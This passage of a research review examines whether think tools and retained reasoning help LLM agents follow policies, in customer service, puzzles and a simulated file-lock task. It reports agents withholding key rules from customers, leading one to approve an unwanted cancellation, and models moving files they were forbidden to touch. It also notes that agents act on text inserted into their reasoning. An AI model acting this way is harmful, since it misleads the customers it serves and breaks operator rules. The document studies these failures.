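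Their main example is a retail task in which a customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose. The hose is part of a pending order with other items, and the agent can only cancel the whole order. Without the think tool, GPT-4o explained this and asked whether the customer wanted to cancel everything. The customer kept the order and went ahead with only the returns. With forced thinking, GPT-4o asked the customer to confirm the cancellation and give a reason, but did not mention the other items. The customer replied that the hose had been ordered by mistake, and so approved a cancellation that would include items they wanted to keep.

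However, the thought the team printed for this case does not mention the rule. In it, GPT-4o listed the orders, called the last one a "pending garden hose order" and planned to ask about the refund method and the reason for cancelling. It may never have noticed the problem.

In a second, similar example from the study's appendix, a customer wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots, all from the same order. The shop didn't allow a return and an exchange on one order. In its thought, the agent noted that all three items belonged to the same order but didn't conclude that it couldn't do both. It then asked the customer to confirm the return and the exchange.

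### Adding the missing information

Li and colleagues tested whether missing information caused wrong actions by editing failed conversations and letting them continue. They took failed runs in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 was forced to think, and paired each with a successful run by the same model on the same task without the tool. They removed pairs in which neither run changed the database, which left 214.

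GPT-4.1 then read the agents' messages, without seeing their thoughts or tool calls, and marked five kinds of information:

- corrections of something the customer had wrong
- the options open to the customer
- rules that limited those options
- consequences of a choice, such as the size of a refund
- useful facts that the agent had looked up without being asked

To mark a message as containing one of these, GPT-4.1 had to copy the exact words that supported the label. This made its labels more consistent when it repeated the work. For rules, agreement between its repeated labels rose from 0.71 to 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. This does not show that the labels were right, because a model can repeat its mistakes.

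For each failed run, the team found the customer's last decision before the agent first changed the database. A language model rewrote the agent's message at that point to include what the agent had disclosed in the successful run but not in the failed one. The same agent and simulated customer then continued the conversation. In a control, the model made the message longer without adding facts. In another version, it added the content of the agent's own thought from the failed run. For the last version, the team reran the agent with forced thinking until it succeeded and used the thoughts from that run.

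The table shows how often the agent's first change to the database became correct, among runs where it had been wrong, and how often the whole task succeeded.

| What the new message added | First change corrected | Task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no new facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed run's own thought | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Information disclosed in the successful run without the tool | 11.7% | 20.2% |
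| Thoughts from a successful run with the tool | 16.4% | 25.5% |

Adding the missing information to the message led to corrected first changes in 56 of 477 replays, nearly double the 29 when the message was only made longer. This is good evidence that telling the customer more can change what the agent does next.

The effect on final success was very small. Providing the missing information rescued 130 of 642 replays, compared with 122 for the longer message. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in retail, the missing information rescued only 11.6% of replays, while the longer message rescued 25.9%. Li and colleagues point out that later steps can still fail after the agent gets the first change right.

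Adding the failed run's own thought corrected barely more first changes than adding words did. This suggests that the thoughts often lacked the crucial fact, as in the two examples. If the agent had worked out the fact but not told the customer, showing the customer the thought should have helped. The failures may therefore be due as much to what the agents thought about as to what they told the customer.

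Many of the original failures may also have been bad luck. The agent succeeded in 19% of replays even with the longer message, which added no facts, probably because each replay gave the agent another chance. When the team reran the agent with forced thinking to collect successful runs, 63% to 83% of the successful runs collected came on the first try, depending on the model and domain.

Another problem is that all the failed runs had forced thinking and none of the successful runs they were compared with did. Corrections and rules were the kinds of information most often missing from the failed runs, but they might be missing just as often from failed runs without the tool. Comparing failed runs with and without forced thinking would show whether forced thinking itself makes agents disclose less.

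### A prompt to disclose more

Li and colleagues then tried to fix this by adding an instruction to the system prompt that told the agent to interact actively with the user and disclose as much information as possible about the database and any potential changes. They tested it on the full retail and airline sets, again with three attempts per task. The table gives the combined pass^1 in percent.

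| Agent | Original prompt | With the disclosure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no think tool | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o, forced thinking | 52.3 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no think tool | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, forced thinking | 59.2 | 62.6 |

With the disclosure prompt, GPT-4o with forced thinking scored almost as high as it had with neither the tool nor the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered a little under two-thirds of its loss. But the prompt also raised GPT-4o's score without the tool. When the prompt was used in both conditions, forced thinking still lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 2.2 points, compared with 5.5 points each under the original prompt. The disclosure prompt removed about half of the gap between forced thinking and no tool.

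The improvement varied by model and domain. GPT-4o with forced thinking gained 12.7 points in the airline domain but only 2.0 in retail. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 0.7 points in airline and gained 5.2 in retail. The airline domain has 50 tasks, so some of this variation is probably noise.

The team also tested ProCoT, an earlier prompting method that has the model assess the state of the dialogue and plan its next move before replying. Without the think tool, ProCoT raised GPT-4o's combined score from 57.8% to 60.0% and left DeepSeek-V3.1 almost unchanged, at 64.4%. Planning before a reply therefore does not always cause the loss that appeared with the forced tool. ProCoT differs from the think tool in its instructions and format, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

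### Solving puzzles with and without the tool

A puzzle-solving agent has no customer to inform, so it avoids the communication problem. Moghe and Chin (2026) tested the think tool on such an agent in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

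Moghe and Chin built a program that divides this work among several copies of DeepSeek V3.2, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. Five copies, called explorers, study the examples and summarize the patterns they find. Five others, called definers, read the summaries and each write a Python function for the rule. The program runs the functions on the example pairs, ranks them by how many pairs they get right and merges those that give the same answer for the new grid. It submits the top two answers, and the puzzle counts as solved if either is correct.

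Explorers and definers both had a think tool. When Moghe and Chin removed it from the definers alone, the share of puzzles solved fell from 57.50% to 51.75%, or 23 fewer of the 400 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, calculated from results paired by puzzle, is 2.5 to 9.0 percentage points. The cost per puzzle also fell, from 25 cents to 17. Removing the definers' chance to correct a partly successful function lowered the share solved by only 0.75 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

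Without the tool, the definers could still reason in writing, because they submitted each function through a form with fields for a summary of the rule, their reasoning and the code. The think tool still improved results. This may be because a definer could use the tool several times before committing to a rule, or because the tool led to more text. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that their test doesn't separate the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of having a private place for it.

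Each configuration in the test ran only once, and Moghe and Chin estimate that scores vary by about 2 points between runs, which the confidence interval does not include. They also chose the main configuration using results from the same 400 puzzles. Still, the loss is nearly three times the estimated variation between runs, so the tool probably did help.

Unlike the customer-service agents, the definers could decide when to think and could solve the task without telling anyone anything. Either difference might explain why the tool helped them. The puzzles also mostly require finding a rule, while a τ-bench agent starts with the rules in its prompt.

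### Putting the thought inside each tool call

A developer can also ask for a thought as part of every action. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, added a "think" field to the arguments of each tool. For a tool f with arguments P, the new version satisfies

f′(P, think) = f(P)

The program removes the thought before it runs the tool, so the thought can affect the result only through the arguments, which the model writes afterwards. For each argument that the method rates as complex, the model also writes a separate justification. In a database query, for instance, it would explain its choice of table and its choice of filters separately.

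Wei and colleagues tested this on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services, with seven models and three runs each. Every model's average success rate rose, by 1.7 to 2.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, improved from 28.7% to 31.2%, and GPT-4o from 57.5% to 59.2%. The gains look consistent, since scores varied by less than a point between runs and all seven models improved on each of the benchmark's three task groups.

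But the test does not isolate the effect of the thought field. Both arms used ReAct, so the control agents already wrote thoughts between actions. Wei and colleagues also automatically tuned the descriptions of the think fields over five rounds, using feedback from a validation set. Better descriptions might have improved the arguments even without more reasoning. The small gain is best attributed to the combination of tuned instructions and a thought placed immediately before the arguments it concerns.

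As a judge, GPT-4o preferred the arguments written with the method in 69.6% of comparisons and the ordinary ones in 18.2%. Wei and colleagues report that the ordinary arguments usually won on simple tools with a single argument, where the extra reasoning added needless complexity. Anthropic likewise advises that simple tool calls gain little from a thinking step.

Reasoning before a tool call can also fail to help. *ToolSearcher* (2026) examined agents that search a large collection for the tools a request needs, and found that an explicit reasoning step did not consistently improve their choices. Without training or rewards aimed at the reasoning itself, the agents often just paraphrased the request. Similarly, GPT-4o's thought about the garden hose mostly restated what the customer wanted and missed the rule that mattered.

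### Turning the conversation into tool calls

In the customer-service tests, agents used a tool to think but spoke to the customer in ordinary messages. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, instead kept the models' built-in reasoning and ran the conversation through a tool. To speak, the model called a tool named "interact", and the other person's reply came back as the tool's result. The model's context therefore held the whole conversation as one long series of tool calls, along with its earlier reasoning.

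The team compared this arrangement with ordinary conversation, with and without thinking. In the ordinary thinking mode, the model reasoned before each message, but the program dropped that reasoning before the next turn. The experiment used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, and 15,678 conversations with simulated partners. There were four kinds of task:

- reaching a private goal in a social situation
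- giving emotional support
- persuading someone to donate part of a $2 payment to charity
- negotiating a price as a buyer

The table gives the main score for each. The buyer's margin is 0 when the agreed price is halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 when it equals the buyer's target.

| Model and set-up | Social goal (0–10) | Emotional support (0–4) | Donation | Buyer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
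| Qwen, no thinking | 7.92 | 1.47 | $0.63 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, ordinary thinking | 8.19 | 1.69 | $0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, ordinary messages with reasoning kept | 8.01 | 1.61 | $0.67 | 0.57 |
| Qwen, conversation as tool calls | 8.66 | 1.90 | $0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek, no thinking | 8.02 | 1.50 | $0.66 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, ordinary thinking | 8.09 | 1.72 | $0.67 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek, conversation as tool calls | 8.41 | 1.92 | $0.69 | 0.51 |

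Both models did best on all four tasks when the conversation ran through tool calls, but the size of the gain varied a lot. Qwen's margin as a buyer rose from 0.51 to 0.73, while DeepSeek's average donation rose by only two cents, about as much as it varied between repeated runs.

The third Qwen row is a control for memory. The tool-call arrangement keeps earlier reasoning, whereas ordinary thinking drops it, so the gain could have come from memory alone. Chen and colleagues therefore ran ordinary conversations that kept Qwen's earlier reasoning in the context. This helped only in the price negotiation, where it accounted for about a quarter of the gain. They couldn't run the same control on DeepSeek, which keeps its reasoning only when it uses tools.

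The models also wrote between 42.0% and 81.5% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than in ordinary thinking mode, depending on the model and task. Better results with shorter reasoning suggest that the format of the conversation can matter more than the amount of thinking.

Chen and colleagues read some of the conversations to see what had changed. In 7 of 18 emotional-support dialogues, models using tool calls asked a targeted question and then used the answer to give concrete help. Models in ordinary thinking mode did this in none of 18 matching dialogues. They chose these scenarios because the scores had improved there, so the counts illustrate how an improvement can happen but don't measure how common it is.

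A likely explanation is that training in tool use taught the models to reason about a result and then choose the next action, and that conversations in this format draw on that skill. Yao and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 that models struggled with formats they had not learned. But Chen and colleagues did not run the tool-call conversations with thinking switched off, so the format might have produced much of the improvement without any written reasoning.

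## How does a written thought change the next action?

A written thought can affect an agent's actions in two ways. Writing it gives the model extra computation before it chooses an action, and the text stays in the context as a note for later turns. In the airline example, the model uses the extra computation to work out that 21 hours have passed since the booking. Five messages later, it can look back at the words "booked 21 hours ago, still within the limit" instead of working this out again.

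Developers pay for every token in the context, so it matters to them whether thoughts help mainly through computation or mainly as memory. In the first case, the agent should reason before each action, but the developer can delete old reasoning to save money. In the second, deleting old reasoning makes the agent's later actions worse.

### Computation and memory

The computation explanation is that writing down a thought lets a model carry out more steps than it could while choosing a single token. These models are transformers, neural networks that choose each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers, each building on the output of the one before. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the layers can perform, the model can't solve it in one pass, even if each step is easy. But if the model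 writes down an intermediate result, that text becomes input for the next token, and the model starts again at the first layer with part of the work done.

Writing intermediate tokens lets a transformer carry out more serial computation, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, before it answers (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024; Zhiyuan Li et al., 2024; Brown-Cohen et al., 2026; as summarised in *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). This is a theoretical result about what a transformer can do in principle, and it doesn't show that a particular decision, such as whether to refund a ticket, needs more steps than a single pass allows.

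One explanation is that a written thought serves as memory. A model reads its whole context for every token it writes, so earlier tool results remain available even without written thoughts. A thought adds a conclusion drawn from those results, so the model doesn't have to draw it again. It can also record things that appear nowhere else in the context, such as a plan or an idea the model has ruled out.

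An experiment can test whether the benefit comes from computation or memory by deleting each thought as soon as the agent has acted on it. The agent should do almost as well as before if the benefit comes from computation, and worse if it comes from memory.

### The file-lock study

Mouseli and Moayedi ran this experiment in a small simulated file system with three log files and a report. Each file is in one of two folders and is either locked or unlocked. The agent issues one command per turn, such as listing a folder, checking a file's lock or moving a file. It has to move every unlocked log file to the archive folder, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

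At the start, the agent sees whether each file is locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The system announces which file changed but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out a file's current state from the history by taking the last state it saw and flipping it once for each later announcement about that file. It can also use a turn to check. An episode lasts at most eight turns.

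Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size. Both can reason before a command or answer directly, so they could switch reasoning on and off without changing the model. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt: only its commands, the commands plus the short replies written alongside them, or both of these plus the full reasoning. The system's responses stayed in the prompt in every condition, so the agent never lost the evidence it needed.

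The main measure is the violation rate:

V = commands aimed at a locked file / all attempts to move or delete a file that was still in the logs folder

From it, Mouseli and Moayedi define two effects:

effect of generating reasoning = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning, then deleted)

effect of retaining reasoning = V(reasoning, then deleted) − V(reasoning, then kept)

In the comparison that tests the effect of generating reasoning, the agent has no earlier reasoning to read in either condition. In the comparison that tests the effect of retaining reasoning, it reasons before every command in both conditions. Each condition had 500 episodes for Qwen3-8B and 300 for Qwen3.5-9B, with the same starting states.

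| Set-up | Qwen3-8B, violation rate | Qwen3-8B, tasks completed | Qwen3.5-9B, violation rate | Qwen3.5-9B, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Reasoning; only commands kept | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning; commands and replies kept | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Reasoning; everything kept | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and retaining it lowered the rate by another 0.5 points. With 95% confidence, the effect of retaining was at most 7.6% of the effect of generating. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating reasoning lowered the rate by 10.4 points and retaining it by 1.4, but this estimate is less precise, and the effect of retaining could have been up to 44% of the effect of generating.

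The agents that reasoned did not avoid violations by doing less. Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 files per episode with reasoning and 0.82 without it. The agents without reasoning also ran their checks. Qwen3-8B checked locks about three times per episode without reasoning and about 1.6 times with it.

Losing track of the toggles caused surprisingly few of the violations. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the last value in its prompt was "locked" and still correct, but the model moved the file anyway. Reasoning helped mainly by connecting a known fact to the rule about it, as in matching a ticket class to a refund policy.

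In these short episodes, retaining reasoning raised the share of tasks Qwen3.5-9B completed by 12.7 percentage points, mostly because the agent more often locked the report before finishing. Mouseli and Moayedi did not examine the retained text for mentions of this goal, which was also in every prompt. Qwen3-8B also wrote less new reasoning when its old reasoning was retained, about 3,600 characters per turn instead of about 8,300.

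The generating effect also appeared in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ranging from 11.5 to 26.4 points. However, all these models come from one developer, and the task is much smaller than running an airline's help desk.

### When old reasoning helps

Keeping an agent's earlier text in the prompt helped much more when the agent did not reason before its current command. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from saved episodes and had the model make each one again with different parts of its earlier text in the prompt. Without current reasoning, keeping all of it cut violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. With current reasoning, violations were already at or below 1 per 100, so there was little left to improve.

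The short replies accounted for almost all of this benefit, and adding the full reasoning changed little. Some of the improvement came from the model not acting. When Qwen3.5-9B retained everything but did no current reasoning, it correctly moved log files only 24 times in the 400 decisions, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and kept only its commands.

Retaining earlier reasoning also helped in longer episodes. Mouseli and Moayedi ran Qwen3-8B for sixteen turns with seven toggles, using 300 episodes per condition. The violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% when the agent reasoned but kept only its commands, and 1.7% when it kept everything. Keeping everything thus lowered the rate by 2.8 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 5.1), compared with 0.5 points in the short episodes. Completed tasks rose from 66.7% to 74.7%. Retaining the short replies without the reasoning made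 no difference in these longer episodes.

Generating reasoning still helped far more than retaining it, adding 24.0 points. But doubling the episode length raised the effect of retention from negligible to measurable, and many real agent tasks last much longer than sixteen turns.

### How a correct note becomes wrong

One of the study's published episodes shows why old notes are a poor substitute for new reasoning. The file beta.log starts locked. After the agent's fourth command, the system reports that the background job has toggled the file, and the agent checks and confirms that it is unlocked. At this point, the note "beta.log is unlocked, so I can move it" would be correct.

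After the sixth command, the system announces that beta.log has been toggled again, so the file, which was locked at the start, is locked once more. In the published episode, the agent had used its sixth command to move the file while it was still unlocked. If it had used that command for something else, its context would still contain the note that beta.log is unlocked, and acting on the note would break the rule. The note was true when the agent wrote it, and nothing in it shows that it is now out of date.

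Mouseli and Moayedi built 75 such cases for each model. In each, the agent had correctly written in its last note about a file that it was unlocked. They then ran the next command in two versions, one with no new event and one in which the system announced a toggle that locked the file. The notes are the agent's short replies, without the longer reasoning. The table shows in how many of the 75 cases the agent moved the file.

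| Model and set-up | No new toggle (move is correct) | New toggle (move breaks the rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning, notes deleted | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning, notes kept | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning, notes kept | 40 | 1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B treated the file almost the same whether or not the system had just announced a toggle. Keeping the notes increased its wrong moves from 10 to 31. With reasoning, both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B responded to the announcement, and Qwen3.5-9B often checked the file before doing anything else.

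Another 75 cases per model tested the opposite change, from locked to unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi combined the two sets into one score for how much the announcement shifted the agent's moves in the right direction, where 1 is a perfect response and 0 is no response. With notes kept, reasoning raised this score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Both scores are still far from 1. In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining wrong moves, the background job had already toggled the same file earlier in the episode, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. In eleven of them, the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still drew the wrong conclusion. Mouseli and Moayedi then numbered the announcements and told the model that each was a separate event. In a new run, this halved the wrong moves from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned,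 but had no clear effect when it did not. The labels contained no lock values, so they helped only a model that was working through the events.

### What the thought has to contain

Extra text before a command might help regardless of its content. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this on 400 saved prompts per model by varying what came between the prompt and the command. They compared no text, as many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens, reasoning the model had written for a different episode, an accurate list of every file's location and lock, and the model's own reasoning. The table gives violations as a share of attempts.

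| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The computation explanation is consistent with the failure of the dots. It concerns tokens that record intermediate results, like those in the model's own reasoning. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so a row of dots can't carry a result from one step to the next. Dots let the model compute more in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps.

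The more surprising control gave the models an accurate table of the lock states that reasoning is supposed to work out, and both models still moved files listed as locked. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. Its violation rate per attempt fell, but its total violations rose. Giving the model the state was not enough, just as it had not been enough when the history already showed "locked", and the model also needed to write out what the state meant for its next command.

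This limits how much a developer can expect from giving an agent the right facts. It may also explain why Anthropic's worked examples helped on τ-bench, since they showed how to use the rules to turn a fact about a booking into a decision. But the models in the lock study are far smaller than Claude, and a larger model may need less help with that step.

### Swapping the reasoning

If the action depends on the thought, replacing the thought should change the action. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with pairs of histories that were identical except for whether a log file was locked at the start. Nothing later in either history mentioned the lock. The model wrote a separate thought for each history. They then swapped the two thoughts and had the model issue a command.

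The models acted on the written reasoning even when it contradicted the file's true state, which was in the prompt. Each test pair had one history in which the file was locked and one in which it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file and moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs. When it was given the locked history with the reasoning written for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. The same swap raised Qwen3.5-9B's wrong moves from 0 to 41 in 104 pairs. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

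The result held for Qwen3-8B when the model had to infer from a toggle whether the file was locked. In these 122 pairs, the researchers changed the opening value, and the background job later flipped the lock once. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the outdated opening value, moving the file in 17 of the versions where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked versions and 37 unlocked ones. With swapped reasoning, it moved the file in 39 locked versions. The swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file after reasoning about either version.

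In a narrower edit, the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or vice versa. Only one pair showed a change in whether the model moved the file. In one edited text, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still included an instruction not to touch it, and the model left the file alone. The command seems to depend more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts listed earlier.

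These tests are strong evidence that the written text can control the next action in this task, even if a model sometimes leans towards an action before it starts writing. They also show that an agent that acts on its reasoning risks acting on a mistake in it, or on text that someone else has inserted, even when the correct information is in the same prompt.

The model's answers about the state are a less reliable guide to its actions. The researchers appended a question about whether a file was locked and measured how well the answers separated locked files from unlocked ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last value in its history was still current, but 0.28 when an odd number of toggles had made it outdated. After its own reasoning, it scored 0.77 on the outdated values. The model still moved locked files despite its near-perfect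 answers on unchanged files, so a correct answer about the state does not guarantee a correct action.

### MiniMax's figures for keeping reasoning

Companies that sell these models report much larger benefits from retaining reasoning. A week after releasing its M2 model, the Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) published scores for the model with its earlier reasoning kept and dropped. Many developers were running M2 in programs that deleted its reasoning after each turn, often because the widely used interface they had chosen could not send it back, and MiniMax wanted them to stop deleting it.

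| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

For the comparison in MiniMax's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the team removed the reasoning from earlier turns before each call to the model, which then reasoned again before acting. M2 therefore generated reasoning in both conditions, as the Qwen models did when Mouseli and Moayedi tested retaining earlier reasoning. Whether earlier reasoning was kept changed the success rate by 23 points on τ²-Bench, but changed the violation rate by only 0.5 points in the eight-turn lock task. These are different measures, but Qwen3-8B's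 success rate in the lock task also hardly changed.

The technical report gives no numbers for this test but describes the gains as consistent, and as particularly large for deep search and software engineering. The BrowseComp figure fits that description, but software engineering had the smallest gain in the earlier post. MiniMax does not explain the difference, though it may have used other coding tests or a later version of the model.

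MiniMax also doesn't say how many times it ran each benchmark. If it ran the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once per condition, the 2.2-point gain would be about three-quarters of a standard error in an unpaired comparison, which could easily be luck. The τ²-Bench gain would be about four standard errors even if it came from a single run of the 114 standard telecom tasks, so something about dropping the reasoning clearly hurt M2 there.

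### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's older Chat Completions API drops a model's reasoning between calls, while its newer Responses API can keep it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* reports that switching to the Responses API and passing earlier reasoning back raised GPT-5's score on the retail domain of τ-bench from 73.9% to 78.2%. The guide attributes the gain to the model being able to refer to its earlier reasoning instead of rebuilding its plan after every tool call.

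OpenAI describes its improvements from the switch as statistically significant but gives no details of the runs. With one attempt at each of 115 retail tasks, a gap of 4.3 points is less than one standard error in an unpaired comparison, so statistical significance would require repeated attempts or a paired analysis. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, report a gain of 5% on the benchmark and credit it entirely to preserved reasoning. This may be the same result, rounded, though 4.3 points is a relative gain of nearly 6%.

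The largest gains appear on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that an agent must learn by acting. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the weak result of its model GPT-5.6 Sol partly to the test program, which discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation as new ones arrived. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised the conversation when it grew too long, and the score tripled. Because OpenAI changed both settings, it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

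Outside results have the same limitation. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two scores for a newer OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in a standard program that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, so it already had some memory. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 in another program that preserved its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The 37-point gain could come from preserving the reasoning, compressing the conversations, or both.

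OpenAI continues to warn developers about lost reasoning. Its interface now drops the reasoning automatically in some cases, such as when a developer edits an earlier part of a conversation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* cautions that answers may then get worse and that the model may use more tokens to repeat work. Qwen3-8B reasoned for longer in the lock task when its old reasoning was missing, which is consistent with the second warning.

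### Why the results differ

Task length explains part of the difference. In the lock study, retention helped more over sixteen turns than over eight, and a web search or a customer-service call can take many more steps. But length can't explain all of it, because M2 gained least on bug fixing, which also takes many steps.

The contents of the rest of the context may matter more than length. In the lock task, every fact the agent needs stays in a short history, so it can easily rebuild a conclusion. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, suggests that a long run also produces partial conclusions and rejected hypotheses that are hard to rebuild after every tool call. A list of search results doesn't show which leads the agent has already ruled out or why. A programming agent may depend less on its notes because its edits stay in the files, where it can read them again. This explanation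 would fit MiniMax's figures, but nobody has tested it directly.

The effect of keeping earlier reasoning also varies between models. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared keeping and dropping reasoning on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. Keeping it raised the scores of Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B by about 3% to 5%. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing in the short lock task, so retention can help it on other work, though by far less than MiniMax reported for M2. Retention helped Qwen3.8-Flash on only one of the four conversation tasks that Chen and colleagues tested. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), a study of reasoning history in tool-using sessions, states in its title that sensitivity to deletion depends on the model.

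Training could explain these differences. MiniMax trained M2 on examples in which reasoning alternates with actions and tool results. OpenAI likewise trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation. If a developer then deletes that reasoning, the model gets a kind of history that was rare in its training, and that alone may make it do worse. The chat format for the Qwen models in the lock study removes old reasoning by default, so deletion is normal for them. Mouseli and Moayedi also had to put the old reasoning back as plain text, a format that may have been unfamiliar to the models and made the reasoning less useful.

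A further experiment in the lock study shows that deleting old reasoning from the history can also stop a model from writing new reasoning, which distorts the comparison. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B with a plain-text prompt instead of its normal chat format. When the history showed only commands, the model imitated it and wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns, compared with 13% when the old reasoning was kept. The violation rate was 17.7% with the reasoning deleted and 7.6% with it kept. Much of that difference probably came from the model continuing to reason rather than from its memory of earlier reasoning. MiniMax did not report how much M2 wrote in each condition, so some of its 23-point gap could have the same cause.

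MiniMax and OpenAI were also testing their own models while advising developers to adopt a particular set-up, and neither published results for individual tasks. Their figures may still be right, and it is sensible to run a model the way its developer trained it, but the size of the effect needs independent replication. A developer could separate the value of the notes from the harm of an unfamiliar format by training one copy of a model with earlier reasoning kept and another with it removed, then testing each copy with and without earlier reasoning and recording how much it wrote.

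## Does thinking help an agent keep to rules?

An agent can gain more from reasoning about its rules when it can't guess them. On τ-bench, the rules are hard to guess mainly in the airline domain. When Yao and colleagues deleted the rules, GPT-4o's score fell by 22.4 percentage points there, compared with 4.4 in retail.

A small loss can also mean that a model couldn't use the rules even when it had them. Without the policy, GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, lost 5.5 points in retail but only 1.2 in the airline domain, where it had scored 10.8% with the policy. Yao and colleagues concluded that it could not process the airline rules, so a separate thinking step might not have helped it follow them.

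Many of the airline rules forbid certain actions. Without the policy, GPT-4o scored far lower on the airline tasks than an agent that does nothing, so it must often have changed bookings it should have left alone. To keep to the rules, an agent therefore has to refrain from acting when it should, as well as work out what the rules allow.

The policy test did not include a condition with thinking, and Anthropic's airline test combined thinking with worked examples. Experiments that give models many explicit rules and compare results with and without thinking provide better evidence.

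### Seven kinds of rule in one task

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, made this comparison with nine models and 200 tasks. In each task, the model has to answer a question by calling tools while keeping to about seven kinds of rule. The rules fall into four groups:

- limits on resources, such as a maximum number of tool calls
- rules of behaviour, such as calling one tool before another
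- the tools' own requirements, such as the values a call must include
- requirements for the length, format or content of the final answer

In one task, the model must find out whether a monument is older than the telephone. The question identifies the monument only by a chain of clues that leads from Plato through Athens, democracy, Benjamin Franklin and Pennsylvania to the Liberty Bell. The model must look up each link with a tool, even if it already knows the answer, and has at most 20 rounds. It must call the tool that identifies philosophers before the tool for historical figures, and may call it only once. It must also end its answer with a full stop.

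A program checks every step. When the model breaks a rule, the program explains the violation and the model can try again. The language model Qwen3-32B drafted the rules and the checking code. Graduate students then revised 44 of the tasks and the checking code for 54 tasks.

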